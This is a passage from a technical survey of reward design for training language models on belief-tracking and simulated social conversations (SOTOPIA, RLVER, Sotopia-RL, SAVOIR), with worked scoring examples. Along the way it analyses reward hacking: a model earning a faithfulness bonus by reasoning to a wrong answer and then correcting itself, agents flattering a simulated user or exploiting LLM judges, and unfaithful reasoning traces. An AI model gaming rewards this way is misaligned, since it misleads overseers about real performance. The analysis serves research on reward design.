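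During training, another language model breaks the output and the reference into short units called atomic actions, such as "pick(apple)" or the attribution of a belief to Alice. The main reward, which the team calls Mind-Reward, measures how much the two lists overlap:

$$R_{\text{Mind}} = 0.2\,R_{\text{atomic}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{local}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{global}}$$

$R_{\text{atomic}}$ compares single units, $R_{\text{local}}$ compares pairs of neighboring units, and $R_{\text{global}}$ compares the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both lists. Outputs with all six headings in the right order earn a further point.

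For the apple scene, the reference plan is to walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice. Suppose the model instead plans to walk to the table, pick up the apple and walk to Alice. If overlap is the share of the reference that the output matches, this plan contains 2 of the 4 units and 1 of the 3 neighboring pairs, and its longest common sequence with the reference covers 2 of the 4 units. It would score $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.33 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ on this layer. The plan would fail because the apple isn't on the table, but it would earn almost half of the reward.

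The table shows a score out of 100 for how well the decisions matched the reference, the percentage of correct actions, and GPT-4o's rating out of 10 for how logically the layers follow from each other and how well they reflect the robot's perspective.

| Model | Decision | Correct actions | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B | 26.6 | 0.2 | 6.07 |
| Mind-Reward only | 24.7 | 0.4 | 6.63 |
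| Supervised only | 43.8 | 10.5 | 8.78 |
| Supervised, then Mind-Reward | 47.1 | 15.4 | 8.87 |
| Humans | 56.7 | 26.3 | 8.19 |

Mind-Reward helped only after supervised fine-tuning, which accounted for most of the improvement. GRPO has little to reinforce when an untrained model produces almost no correct actions. The team did not try rewarding only the final action, so the results don't show whether rewarding the earlier layers helped. GPT-4o also rated both supervised models above the humans, who were much better at choosing actions, so layers that appear to follow from each other evidently don't guarantee a good decision.

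In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can misread the scene and still choose the right action, as long as it finds the object's final location. This is a weakness of the task as much as of the reward. To help Alice, the model needs to know that she is looking for the apple and that the apple is in the fridge. It can get the belief layer wrong and still help her, because it doesn't need to know where she thinks the apple is.

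*BASIS* (2026) describes a similar reward for assistants that help users over several turns. The model states the user's belief and profile before it proposes a solution. The reward gives a weight of 0.25 each to the belief and the profile, 0.4 to the solution and 0.1 to the format. A correctly formatted response would earn 0.6 if it described the user perfectly but offered a useless solution, and 0.5 if it solved the problem but misread the user. That weighting makes sense for teaching a model to describe users, but a user would presumably prefer the response that solved the problem.

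### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Even a reward that checks content perfectly could produce a model that writes an accurate account of the characters' beliefs and reaches its answer some other way. *LIFT* gives a way to measure this. *LIFT* (2025) defines a trace as faithful if the model's answer causally depends on its steps. The test replaces a step $r_i$ in the trace $r$ with a false one to make an altered trace $r^{(i)}$, and measures how much less likely the original answer $a$ to the question $q$ becomes:

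$$\text{Faithfulness}(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

If replacing the donuts in Tanya's rule with a cup of coffee left the probability of the right answer at 0.9, the score would be 0, meaning the donuts had no influence on the answer. If the probability fell to 0.3, the score would be about 1.1.

No published study seems to have altered the traces of a model trained with rewards for belief-tracking traces and then checked that same model's answers. The trace-transfer tests and Zhong and colleagues' counterfactual rewrites don't do this, and GPT-4o's ratings in *MindPower* are no substitute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates behavioral faithfulness, which a reader can judge from the traces alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, where the trace determines the action. Only an intervention on the trace can establish mechanistic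 faithfulness.

Evidence from general reasoning models gives reason for caution about how faithful reasoning traces are. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that rewarding outcomes made traces only modestly more faithful, and that the improvement leveled off. Neither finding covers training that rewards the trace itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports more promising results from training methods that force the relevant information to pass through the trace.

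The closest experiment to the missing test is in *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. It compares the model's decisions after complete reasoning, after truncated reasoning and after neutral filler text. If filler works as well as the real trace, the content of the trace isn't driving the decision. One version of the training rewards this dependence directly:

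$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

Here dep is 1 if completing the reasoning changes the decision the model would have made from a truncated version, and 0 otherwise. So a correct decision earns 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the trace and 1 if it doesn't.

This could be adapted to belief questions, but a model could exploit the bonus. The final decision must be correct and differ from the truncated one, so the truncated decision must be wrong. A model could therefore earn the bonus by reasoning towards the wrong answer and correcting itself in the last sentence. On a Sally-Anne question, it could argue that Sally will look in the box, then switch to the basket.

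## Simulated social settings and how success in them is scored

Training an agent on conversations requires a partner for it to talk to, a goal for each side, and a way to score the conversation. Much of the work on social goals takes all three from SOTOPIA, the role-playing environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built.

### How a SOTOPIA conversation runs

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write 40 characters and 90 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Each scenario has a context that both characters know and a private goal for each.

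How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything in each other's profile except the secret. Acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

The two agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when one agent leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 then scores both agents from the transcript.

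In one scenario, a seller asks $650 for a new Samsung Galaxy S8. The seller's private target is $610 and the buyer's is $454. Each faces a penalty for doing significantly worse than the target and a bonus for beating it. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any concession took the price above its target. When a person played the same buyer, the seller dropped to $620 and mentioned that this was slightly above his target, which gave away most of his private goal. The buyer then pointed out that a private sale comes without a warranty and offered $400.

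No price satisfies both sides, because their targets are $156 apart. The judge therefore has to decide how much credit a partial success deserves.

Zhou and colleagues had people play the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. On the judge's 10-point scale for reaching the goal, people averaged 6.15 with human partners and 5.95 with GPT-4 as their partner, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with human partners. People used about 17 words per turn, compared with 45 for GPT-4.

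### Seven scores and their average

The judge gives each agent seven scores, with a written reason for each.

| Score | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered |
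| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

The overall score is the plain average. Suppose an agent gets 8 for its goal, 9 for believability, 5 for knowledge, 3 for the relationship, 1 for financial benefit, and 0 for both secrets and rules:

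$$\frac{8 + 9 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0}{7} = \frac{26}{7} \approx 3.7$$

The agent did well and broke no rules, although that average looks low out of 10. The highest possible average is $40/7 \approx 5.7$, because perfect discretion and perfect manners each score 0. The lowest is about −4.3.

All seven ranges span ten points, so a point on one score offsets a point on any other. If their other scores match, an agent that gets 8 for its goal and −3 for leaking a secret has the same average as one that gets 5 for its goal and leaks nothing. Some scores also hardly vary in practice. Across the four models Zhou and colleagues compared, the average for social rules ranged only from −0.11 to −0.07, while the average for goals ranged from 4.10 to 7.62. The overall score is therefore a poor way to detect bad behavior.

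### Who gives the grade

SOTOPIA uses an outside judge that can see both private goals. The partner could also rate the agent, based on its own goals and how the conversation went. For the phone sale, a program could compare the agreed price with the buyer's $454, but it would score an honest buyer and one who invented a rival offer the same if they reached the same price. A judge with access to the buyer's profile might catch the lie, but the seller probably wouldn't.

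Outside judges are common in training as well as testing. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses a judge's goal score for each participant, from 0 to 10, as the training reward. The judge's instructions repeat SOTOPIA's goal instructions almost word for word, so the agent trains on the same scoring criteria later used to test it.

### How well the judge agrees with people

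Zhou and colleagues had two trained annotators rate each of about 200 conversations using the same instructions as GPT-4. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none. The last column shows how much the annotators agreed with each other beyond chance (kappa), after the team grouped the scores into five bands.

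| Score | GPT-4 and humans, model playing | GPT-4 and humans, person playing | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | n/a | 0.95 |

GPT-4's goal score predicts human ratings best, which is why later teams train on it. Its believability and knowledge scores predict them much less well. The annotators also didn't agree closely with each other on believability or relationship, so their average rating isn't a very reliable standard for those two.

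The annotators agreed almost perfectly on secrets, probably because most agents leaked nothing and got 0. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and theirs then depends on a few leaks, which GPT-4 scored leniently. Its scores for secrets and social rules were often much higher than the human ones, and its other scores also tended to be higher where the two differed.

Switching judges or giving more detailed instructions didn't help at the time. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, reached a correlation of only 0.24 on the goal score. When the team gave GPT-4 a description of each band of the scale, its correlation on social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59.

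### SOTOPIA-π: learning from well-rated conversations

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, were among the first to use these ratings for training. They started with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 invent new scenarios. Training had two stages:

- **Behavior cloning.** Two copies of GPT-4 played out each scenario with different pairs of characters, and GPT-4 rated how well each side reached its goal. The team kept the better conversations and fine-tuned Mistral to reproduce them turn by turn.
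- **Self-reinforcement.** Two copies of the cloned model then played the scenarios. The team kept the top 20 percent of conversations for each scenario and fine-tuned the model on those.

The ratings only decided which conversations went into the training set. The model never learned from conversations that failed the filter, and those that passed counted equally, whether they were rated 8 or 10.

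Behavior cloning and self-reinforcement together raised Mistral's goal score across all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios from 5.07 to 7.62, with GPT-3.5 as the partner and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 also scored 7.62 as an agent. Behavior cloning alone reached 7.27 and self-reinforcement alone 5.83, so most of the gain came from imitating GPT-4.

The team also had people rate 28 conversations per model from the harder scenarios. The table gives the goal scores from both kinds of rater, the correlation between those scores, and the goal score people gave the GPT-3.5 partner.

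| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Correlation | Partner's human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.76 | 2.98 |
| Self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.86 | 4.13 |
| Behavior cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 0.73 | 4.86 |
| Both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 0.58 | 5.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | n/a | 4.08 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.86 | 3.64 |

The improvement in human ratings was a little over half the improvement in GPT-4's ratings. The fully trained model was nearly as good as GPT-4 by GPT-4's ratings, but only about as good as GPT-3.5 by human ratings. Its gain over the untrained model in human ratings narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.059$), which isn't surprising with 28 conversations.

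GPT-4 overrated the untrained model by 0.36 points and the fully trained one by 1.42, while the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.58. The team concluded that judges overestimate models trained specifically for social interaction. A preference for conversations that sound like its own can't fully explain this, because GPT-4 overrated itself by only 0.64 points. A later section covers how agents come to exploit such judges.

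In the last column, the GPT-3.5 partner scored 5.55 on its own goal against the fully trained model and 3.64 against GPT-4. The trained model scored lower than its partner, at 4.29. The team takes the partner's gains as a sign that the two sides agreed more often. The trained model may also have learned to concede, which would suit a cooperative scenario better than a phone sale.

The other human ratings were more encouraging. Compared with the untrained model, believability rose by 2.05 points, relationship by 1.91 and social rules by 1.11. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 49.2 to 48.6 percent. Self-reinforcement without cloning lowered it to 43.5 percent.

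The team tested safety with a single scenario in which one character wants to injure somebody. Over nine conversations, the fully trained model expressed an intention to do so 44 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4 and down from 100 percent for the untrained model. But the models trained with only one of the two stages stayed at 100 percent and used more toxic words than the untrained model. Nine conversations about one scenario are too little evidence to show whether the training makes a model safer.

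The plain average caused a problem here too. Across all 90 scenarios, the cloned model scored higher overall than GPT-4 (3.41 against 3.31) despite a lower goal score. Its advantage came mainly from the knowledge score, one of the scores on which GPT-4 and human raters agree least.

Wang, Yu and colleagues suggested replacing their one-off filtering with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new conversations and learning from their scores, and later work has done so. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses a judge to score each utterance's contribution, *SAVOIR* (2026) trains a reward model on per-utterance scores, and *SocialRL* (2026) rewards each utterance on several social scores during multi-turn training with PPO.

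### When the partner gives the grade

In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an agent talks to a simulated user who needs emotional support, and the user supplies the reward. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, who has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

After each of the agent's replies, the user model reasons about how the reply would make the person it is simulating feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message in that mood. The conversation lasts up to ten turns and ends early if the score falls to 0 or the user achieves their goal. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

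The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 such situations, including academic stress and conflicts with other people. They compared PPO and GRPO, each with and without a reasoning trace before every reply. The table shows the average final emotion score in new support conversations and in everyday chat, which was not part of the training.

| Model | Support conversations | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 37.8 |
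| PPO, no trace | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, with trace | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no trace | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with trace | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The best model gained 66 points in support conversations and nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark at the time. In everyday chat it gained 24 points and remained 21 points behind Gemini. Some of the gain in support conversations probably comes from learning what this simulator scores highly, since DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. Models trained without a reasoning trace tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", but a trace helped less under GRPO than under PPO.

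A program can read the simulator's emotion scores, which the team calls verifiable, but it can't check whether the person would be at 70 rather than 50. The team's best evidence for the scores is that they correlate with a psychological questionnaire about relationships. Even an accurate score would measure how the user feels at the end, not whether the advice was good, so an agent could raise it by flattery, as a later section discusses.

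### When a program checks the outcome

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the goal score against real outcomes. The study uses 180 everyday problems, written by the team, in which two people have to agree on a plan. In one problem, Maya asks her colleague Leo to help with tomorrow's client pitch, and only Maya knows whether she can attend. In one version she can and just wants a slide reviewed, and in the other she can't, so Leo has to present. "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind, but it is wrong when she can attend.

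When the conversation ends, each agent separately fills in a form with the agreed plan. A program checks whether the two forms match and whether the plan fits both people's private conditions. A judge then checks whether the conversation supports the plan, for instance, whether anyone claimed authority they lacked. A conversation succeeds only if it passes both checks.

Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models, each with Qwen3-8B as the partner, and also had Qwen3.8-Max give SOTOPIA's seven scores. Of the conversations with a goal score of 8 or more, 36 percent failed at least one check. Apart from Qwen3-8B, the models had average goal scores between 9.1 and 9.8, but their success rates ranged from 50 to 83 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but a much lower success rate (52 against 83 percent).

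The 36 percent of highly rated conversations counted as failures include some that produced a workable plan and failed only the judge's check. In one case, two people had different time slots for a shared table. The agent wrongly said that the slots overlapped and its partner accepted this, but both still filled in a workable plan. GPT-5.6 Luna reached a workable plan in 74 percent of its conversations, and in about 22 percent it did so but failed the judge's check. A weak partner could also spoil a good agent's result by filling in the form incorrectly.

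The team compared its new judge with people only on whether the conversation supported the plan. Two experts agreed with Qwen3.8-Max on 82 percent of cases in a small pilot, and another model, Kimi-K3, agreed with it on 90 percent of a larger set. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison of all seven scores using a judge of this generation, although *One Model, All Roles* (2026) already relies on GPT-5-Chat to assign them.

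Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the outcome, with 0.8 points for a workable plan and 0.2 for a conversation that supports it. Their own training method, which also spreads the reward over the turns, raised the success rate from 20.4 to 28.3 percent. GRPO reached 26.3 percent, or five fewer successful conversations out of 240. Most of the improvement came from the judge's check of whether the conversation supports the plan, even though this carried the smaller weight. The share of conversations that passed this check rose from 25.8 to 35.4 percent, while the share with a workable plan rose only from 49.6 to 52.9 percent.

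## Dividing a conversation's score among its utterances

A conversation is usually scored once, at the end, even if the agent has spoken ten times. Credit assignment means deciding how much each utterance contributed to the outcome. Basic GRPO gives every token in the conversation the same advantage. If a seller builds rapport, asks good questions and then mistakenly reveals her lowest price, training discourages the good questions along with the mistake. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake all get equal credit.

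The exact way to measure an utterance's contribution would be to compare it with alternatives at the same point in the same conversation, continuing each version to the end. But as *MICA* (2026) explains, the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. Four alternatives at each of eight turns would require 65,536 conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that take less computation, most of which rely on a language model's judgment at some step.

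### Comparing segments of good and bad conversations

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) avoids scoring individual utterances. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Earlier researchers had extended DPO from single responses to whole conversations, but this treats every line of the worse conversation as bad, including the sensible ones. Two conversations that start from scratch may also differ only because the partner behaved differently.

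The team instead compared matching segments of two conversations with the same beginning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate GPT-4-turbo and had it play 310 training scenarios against itself and against GPT-4o. They then processed each conversation with a goal score below 7 in three steps:

1. GPT-4o picked a turn that was important for the goal and that the agent could have handled better.
2. The agent replayed the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best replay had a higher goal or relationship score than the original, the two formed a pair. Otherwise the team discarded the conversation.
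3. GPT-4o marked the segment of the better conversation that made the difference, and the team took a segment of the same length from the worse one.

This produced 1,019 pairs. In 89 percent of them the segment was three turns long, which means two utterances by the agent with the partner's reply in between. For each pair, training minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w \mid h_t^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right]\right)$$

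Here $y_t^w$ and $y_t^l$ are the agent's utterances in the better and the worse segment, $h_t$ is the dialogue before each one, and $e$ is the faulty turn. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more likely an utterance has become since training began. The loss falls as this fraction grows for the better utterances relative to the worse ones.

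The segments have equal lengths because the derived reward for each utterance contains an unknown constant, and the constants cancel only if both segments contain the same number of utterances. When the team made the worse segment longer than the better one, training collapsed and the models could no longer hold a conversation. But the constant can't fully explain the collapse, because a version that used everything after the faulty turn, whatever the two lengths, trained without trouble.

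The table shows average goal scores with GPT-4o as the partner. The hard set contains the 14 most difficult of SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios.

| Model | All scenarios | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 7.70 | 6.17 |
| After imitating GPT-4-turbo | 7.53 | 5.71 |
| DPO on single responses | 7.80 | 6.37 |
| Preferences between whole conversations (ETO) | 8.02 | 6.47 |
| Preferences between segments (SDPO) | 8.13 | 6.69 |
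| GPT-4o | 7.90 | 6.10 |

Imitation alone lowered the scores, which the team attributes to the agent becoming easier to persuade. SDPO then raised them above their original level, but its lead over training on whole conversations was only 0.11 points on the full set, and each figure comes from a single test run. A version that always used three turns scored 8.10, only 0.03 less than the version in which GPT-4o chose the segments.

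Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choice of faulty turn in 40 cases. On average they judged 27.3 correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong. By the paper's counts, about 85 percent of the 1,202 faulty turns GPT-4o located led to a better replay. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o chose well, because chance could produce a similar figure. If the original conversation and its five replays were equally good on average and never tied, a replay would be best five times in six. The team had also picked the originals for their low scores, which would make a better replay more likely. Replays from randomly chosen turns would have shown how much GPT-4o's choice mattered.

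### Multiplying the score by each line's importance

The *Sotopia-RL* team gave every utterance its own reward. Two copies of GPT-4o played 100 scenarios, and a judge, again GPT-4o, scored each conversation. It then read the whole conversation again and rated how important each of one agent's utterances had been to the result, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3. Dividing by the maximum gives an attribution $\mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$ between 0 and 1 for utterance $a_t$ in conversation $\tau$. The reward for the utterance is this attribution times the conversation's score $G$:

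$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$$

The team repeated this for several of SOTOPIA's scores, rescaled the results to a common range and averaged them:

$$x_{t,d} = \frac{r_{t,d} - m_d}{M_d - m_d}, \qquad R_t = \frac{\gamma_1 x_{t,1} + \dots + \gamma_N x_{t,N}}{N}$$

Here $R_t$ is the utterance's final reward, $d$ indexes the $N$ types of score, $m_d$ and $M_d$ are the lowest and highest rewards for type $d$, and $\gamma_d$ is that type's weight. The final version uses the goal, relationship and knowledge scores, weighted equally.

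Suppose Rosa wants her neighbor Sam to look after her dog for the weekend. She first asks about his new job. Then she asks him to take the dog and offers to water his plants in return, and he agrees. Finally she says she'll bring the dog's food on Friday. The judge gives the conversation 9 for goal, 3 for relationship and 6 for knowledge. Suppose also that rewards in the data range from 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge, and from −5 to 5 for relationship. The table shows the attribution, the reward and the rescaled reward for each line.

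| Rosa's line | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the job | 0 → 0 → 0 | 2/3 → 2 → 0.7 | 1 → 6 → 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Makes the request and offer | 1 → 9 → 0.9 | 1/3 → 1 → 0.6 | 1/3 → 2 → 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Mentions the food | 1/3 → 3 → 0.3 | 1/3 → 1 → 0.6 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0.30 |

Under the goal score alone, the question about the job would earn nothing. With three scores it earns almost as much as the request.

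If Sam had refused and the goal score had been 2, the request would have received a rescaled goal reward of 0.2 instead of 0.9, even with the same attribution. A good line in a failed conversation therefore loses most of its credit, which the team intended because it wanted to favor strong lines from successful conversations. But the goal reward can't be negative, so a line that ruins the conversation can't score lower than an irrelevant greeting.

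The rescaling formula does not specify whether the minimum and maximum come from one conversation or the whole dataset. If they come from one conversation, its score $G$ appears in every term and cancels out, so the request would get a goal reward of 1 whether Sam agreed or refused. The method therefore works as described only if the minimum and maximum come from the whole dataset, as in the example.

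The judge can't supply these ratings while the agent is learning, because it needs the completed conversation. The team therefore trained a reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the reward from the utterance and the dialogue up to that point. The agent, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and then trained with GRPO one turn at a time. For each dialogue, it wrote 16 candidate replies, which the reward model scored. The candidates all start from the same point and can be scored without simulating the rest of the conversation, so the method avoids exponential growth in computation. But during training the agent never encounters the conversations its own replies would lead to. The next section describes *SocialRL* and other methods that train over several turns.

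### How much the attribution and the extra scores helped

With GPT-4o as its partner, the model trained with *Sotopia-RL* scored 7.17 on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the same role. Of four rival training methods, the best on the hard set injects strategies during training and scored 6.87. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and EPO, a method that trains the model to generate strategies (8.41), scored slightly higher than *Sotopia-RL*. Adaptive Social Learning reached 7.50 on the hard set, but it reasons before speaking and uses more than 640 tokens per utterance.

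The lead over GPT-4o on the hard set is smaller than the variation between reported scores for the same method. The paper also reports 7.39 for the same model, partner and judge, and *SAVOIR* later reports 6.68 from rerunning the official code.

The next table compares ways of dividing the score. These tests used the hard set with the imitation-trained model as the partner, so the scores aren't comparable with the 7.17.

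| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The full goal score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The full goal score for the most important utterance, 0 for the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the goal score | 6.74 |
| Goal score times attribution | 7.21 |
| Relationship score times attribution | 7.24 |
| Knowledge score times attribution | 6.93 |
| Average of goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |
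| Average of these three and believability | 6.30 |

Giving every utterance the full score made the model much worse than using no reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that GRPO compares 16 replies to the same dialogue, but a reward model trained on these labels mostly learns to predict how well the conversation will go, so it is little help in picking the best of the 16. Dividing the score into shares that add up to it did no better than imitation, possibly because this penalizes lines in long conversations, where each share is smaller.

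The improvement from adding scores is harder to interpret. Training on the relationship score alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal score did, and training on all three scores added another 0.6 points. But doubling the weight of any one score lowered the result to between 7.05 and 7.41. The main text says that the weights have little effect, while the appendix says that changing them consistently hurts performance, which fits these results better. Because the method is so sensitive to its weights, part of its best result may be due to chance.

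Human raters saw a smaller benefit from training on all three scores than GPT-4o did. Two of four trained annotators rated each of 28 conversations per model. They gave the model trained on the goal score alone 5.80 and the one trained on all three scores 5.89, a difference of 0.09 compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings. They gave the SOTOPIA-π model 5.41, so they noticed an improvement from utterance-level rewards but hardly any from the extra scores. The team also argues that using several scores makes reward hacking less likely, a claim that a later section examines.

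The reward also ignored SOTOPIA's score for keeping secrets, and the model became worse at keeping them. On the full set, its average secrets score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after training on the three scores. When the team doubled one of the weights, the score fell as low as −1.31.

### Shapley values

*SAVOIR* criticizes *Sotopia-RL* for crediting an utterance based on what followed it in one particular conversation rather than on what it makes possible, and for letting the judge divide the credit by intuition. *SAVOIR* instead estimates an utterance's value by simulating how the conversation could continue, then divides the credit with a formula from game theory.

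The formula is the Shapley value, which divides what a group achieves among its members. Each member's share is the average amount that they add when they join, over all the orders in which the members could join. For utterance $i$ among $n$ utterances,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the utterances, $S$ is a subset without utterance $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when the agent has said only the lines in $S$.

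Suppose line A is Rosa's offer to water Sam's plants and line B is her promise that the dog sleeps through the night. The expected score is 2 with neither line, 5 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 9 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 − 2 = 3 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| B, then A | 9 − 3 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The shares add up to 7, the gain from having both lines. Simpler rules give totals other than 7 because the lines work better together. Crediting each line with the drop in score when it is removed from the full conversation gives A 6 and B 4, a total of 10. Crediting each line with the gain when it is added on its own gives A 3 and B 1, a total of 4. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent fails only if two steps both go wrong. Testing one step at a time makes both look fully responsible if the other step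 stays wrong, and neither look responsible if the other step is correct. Shapley values split the blame equally.

### Estimating the value of a conversation with lines missing

The conversation in which Rosa made the offer but never mentioned the dog's sleep didn't happen, so its score has to be estimated. To estimate $v(S)$, *SAVOIR* rebuilds the dialogue with only the lines in $S$ and the partner's reply to each of them. Two models then continue this shortened dialogue to the end, twice, and a judge scores each result on goal, relationship and knowledge. The value is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, averaged over the two runs.

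Even a short conversation has many subsets. With 8 lines there are 256, and with 16 there are 65,536. The team samples up to $12n + 2$ of them, with a limit of 200, and favors subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the lines. It then uses a method called KernelSHAP, a weighted regression that finds the credits whose sums best match the sampled values. For a conversation with 8 lines, this takes 98 subsets and 196 simulated endings. (The paper gives these figures for 16 lines, where its own formula gives 194 subsets.)

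Removing lines can leave a dialogue that doesn't make sense. In the paper's example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game, and Benjamin wants help with a speech. In her third line, Mia offers to finish in five minutes and then write him an outline. In her fourth, she welcomes the agreement and suggests getting started. One subset leaves out the third line but keeps the fourth, so Mia welcomes an agreement they haven't made. The value of that subset partly measures how the simulated partner responds to a confusing conversation.

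The last step before training the reward model, rescaling the credits, also discards much of what the Shapley values provide. In the same example, Mia's four lines get credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the gain from 5.0 to 8.0. The team then rescales them to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Rosa's credits of 4.5 and 2.5 would become 10 and 0, as if line B had contributed nothing. If every conversation goes through this step, even the best line in a disastrous conversation gets 10. The rescaled credits also no longer add up to the gain, a property that is one of the main arguments for Shapley values.

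### SAVOIR's results and the reasoning models

The agent was again a Qwen2.5-7B model, trained first to imitate GPT-4o and then with GRPO. The table shows goal scores on the hard set with GPT-4o as the partner and with each model playing both sides.

| Model | GPT-4o as partner | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| SAVOIR | 7.18 | 7.93 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.69 | 6.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.64 | 6.33 |
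| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 6.70 | 5.67 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 6.65 | 5.69 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (reasoning) | 6.33 | 5.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 6.20 | 5.86 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 6.19 | 5.35 |

With GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR scores 7.18, which is 7.5 percent higher than the 6.68 its team got by rerunning *Sotopia-RL*. But the original *Sotopia-RL* paper reports 7.17, almost the same as SAVOIR's score. The team is right that a fair comparison needs both methods on the same hardware, but one rerun isn't enough to tell whether SAVOIR is better or the rerun went badly.

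The comparison in which each model plays both sides seems to contain an error. On the full set, the table gives *Sotopia-RL* a goal score of 7.80 and an overall score of 3.55, against 8.43 and 3.85 for SAVOIR. But 7.80 and 3.55 are exactly the scores that the *Sotopia-RL* paper reports for its imitation-trained model. After reinforcement learning, that paper's model reached a goal score of 8.57 with the imitation-trained model as its partner, so SAVOIR's claimed 8.1 percent improvement in goal score probably doesn't exist.

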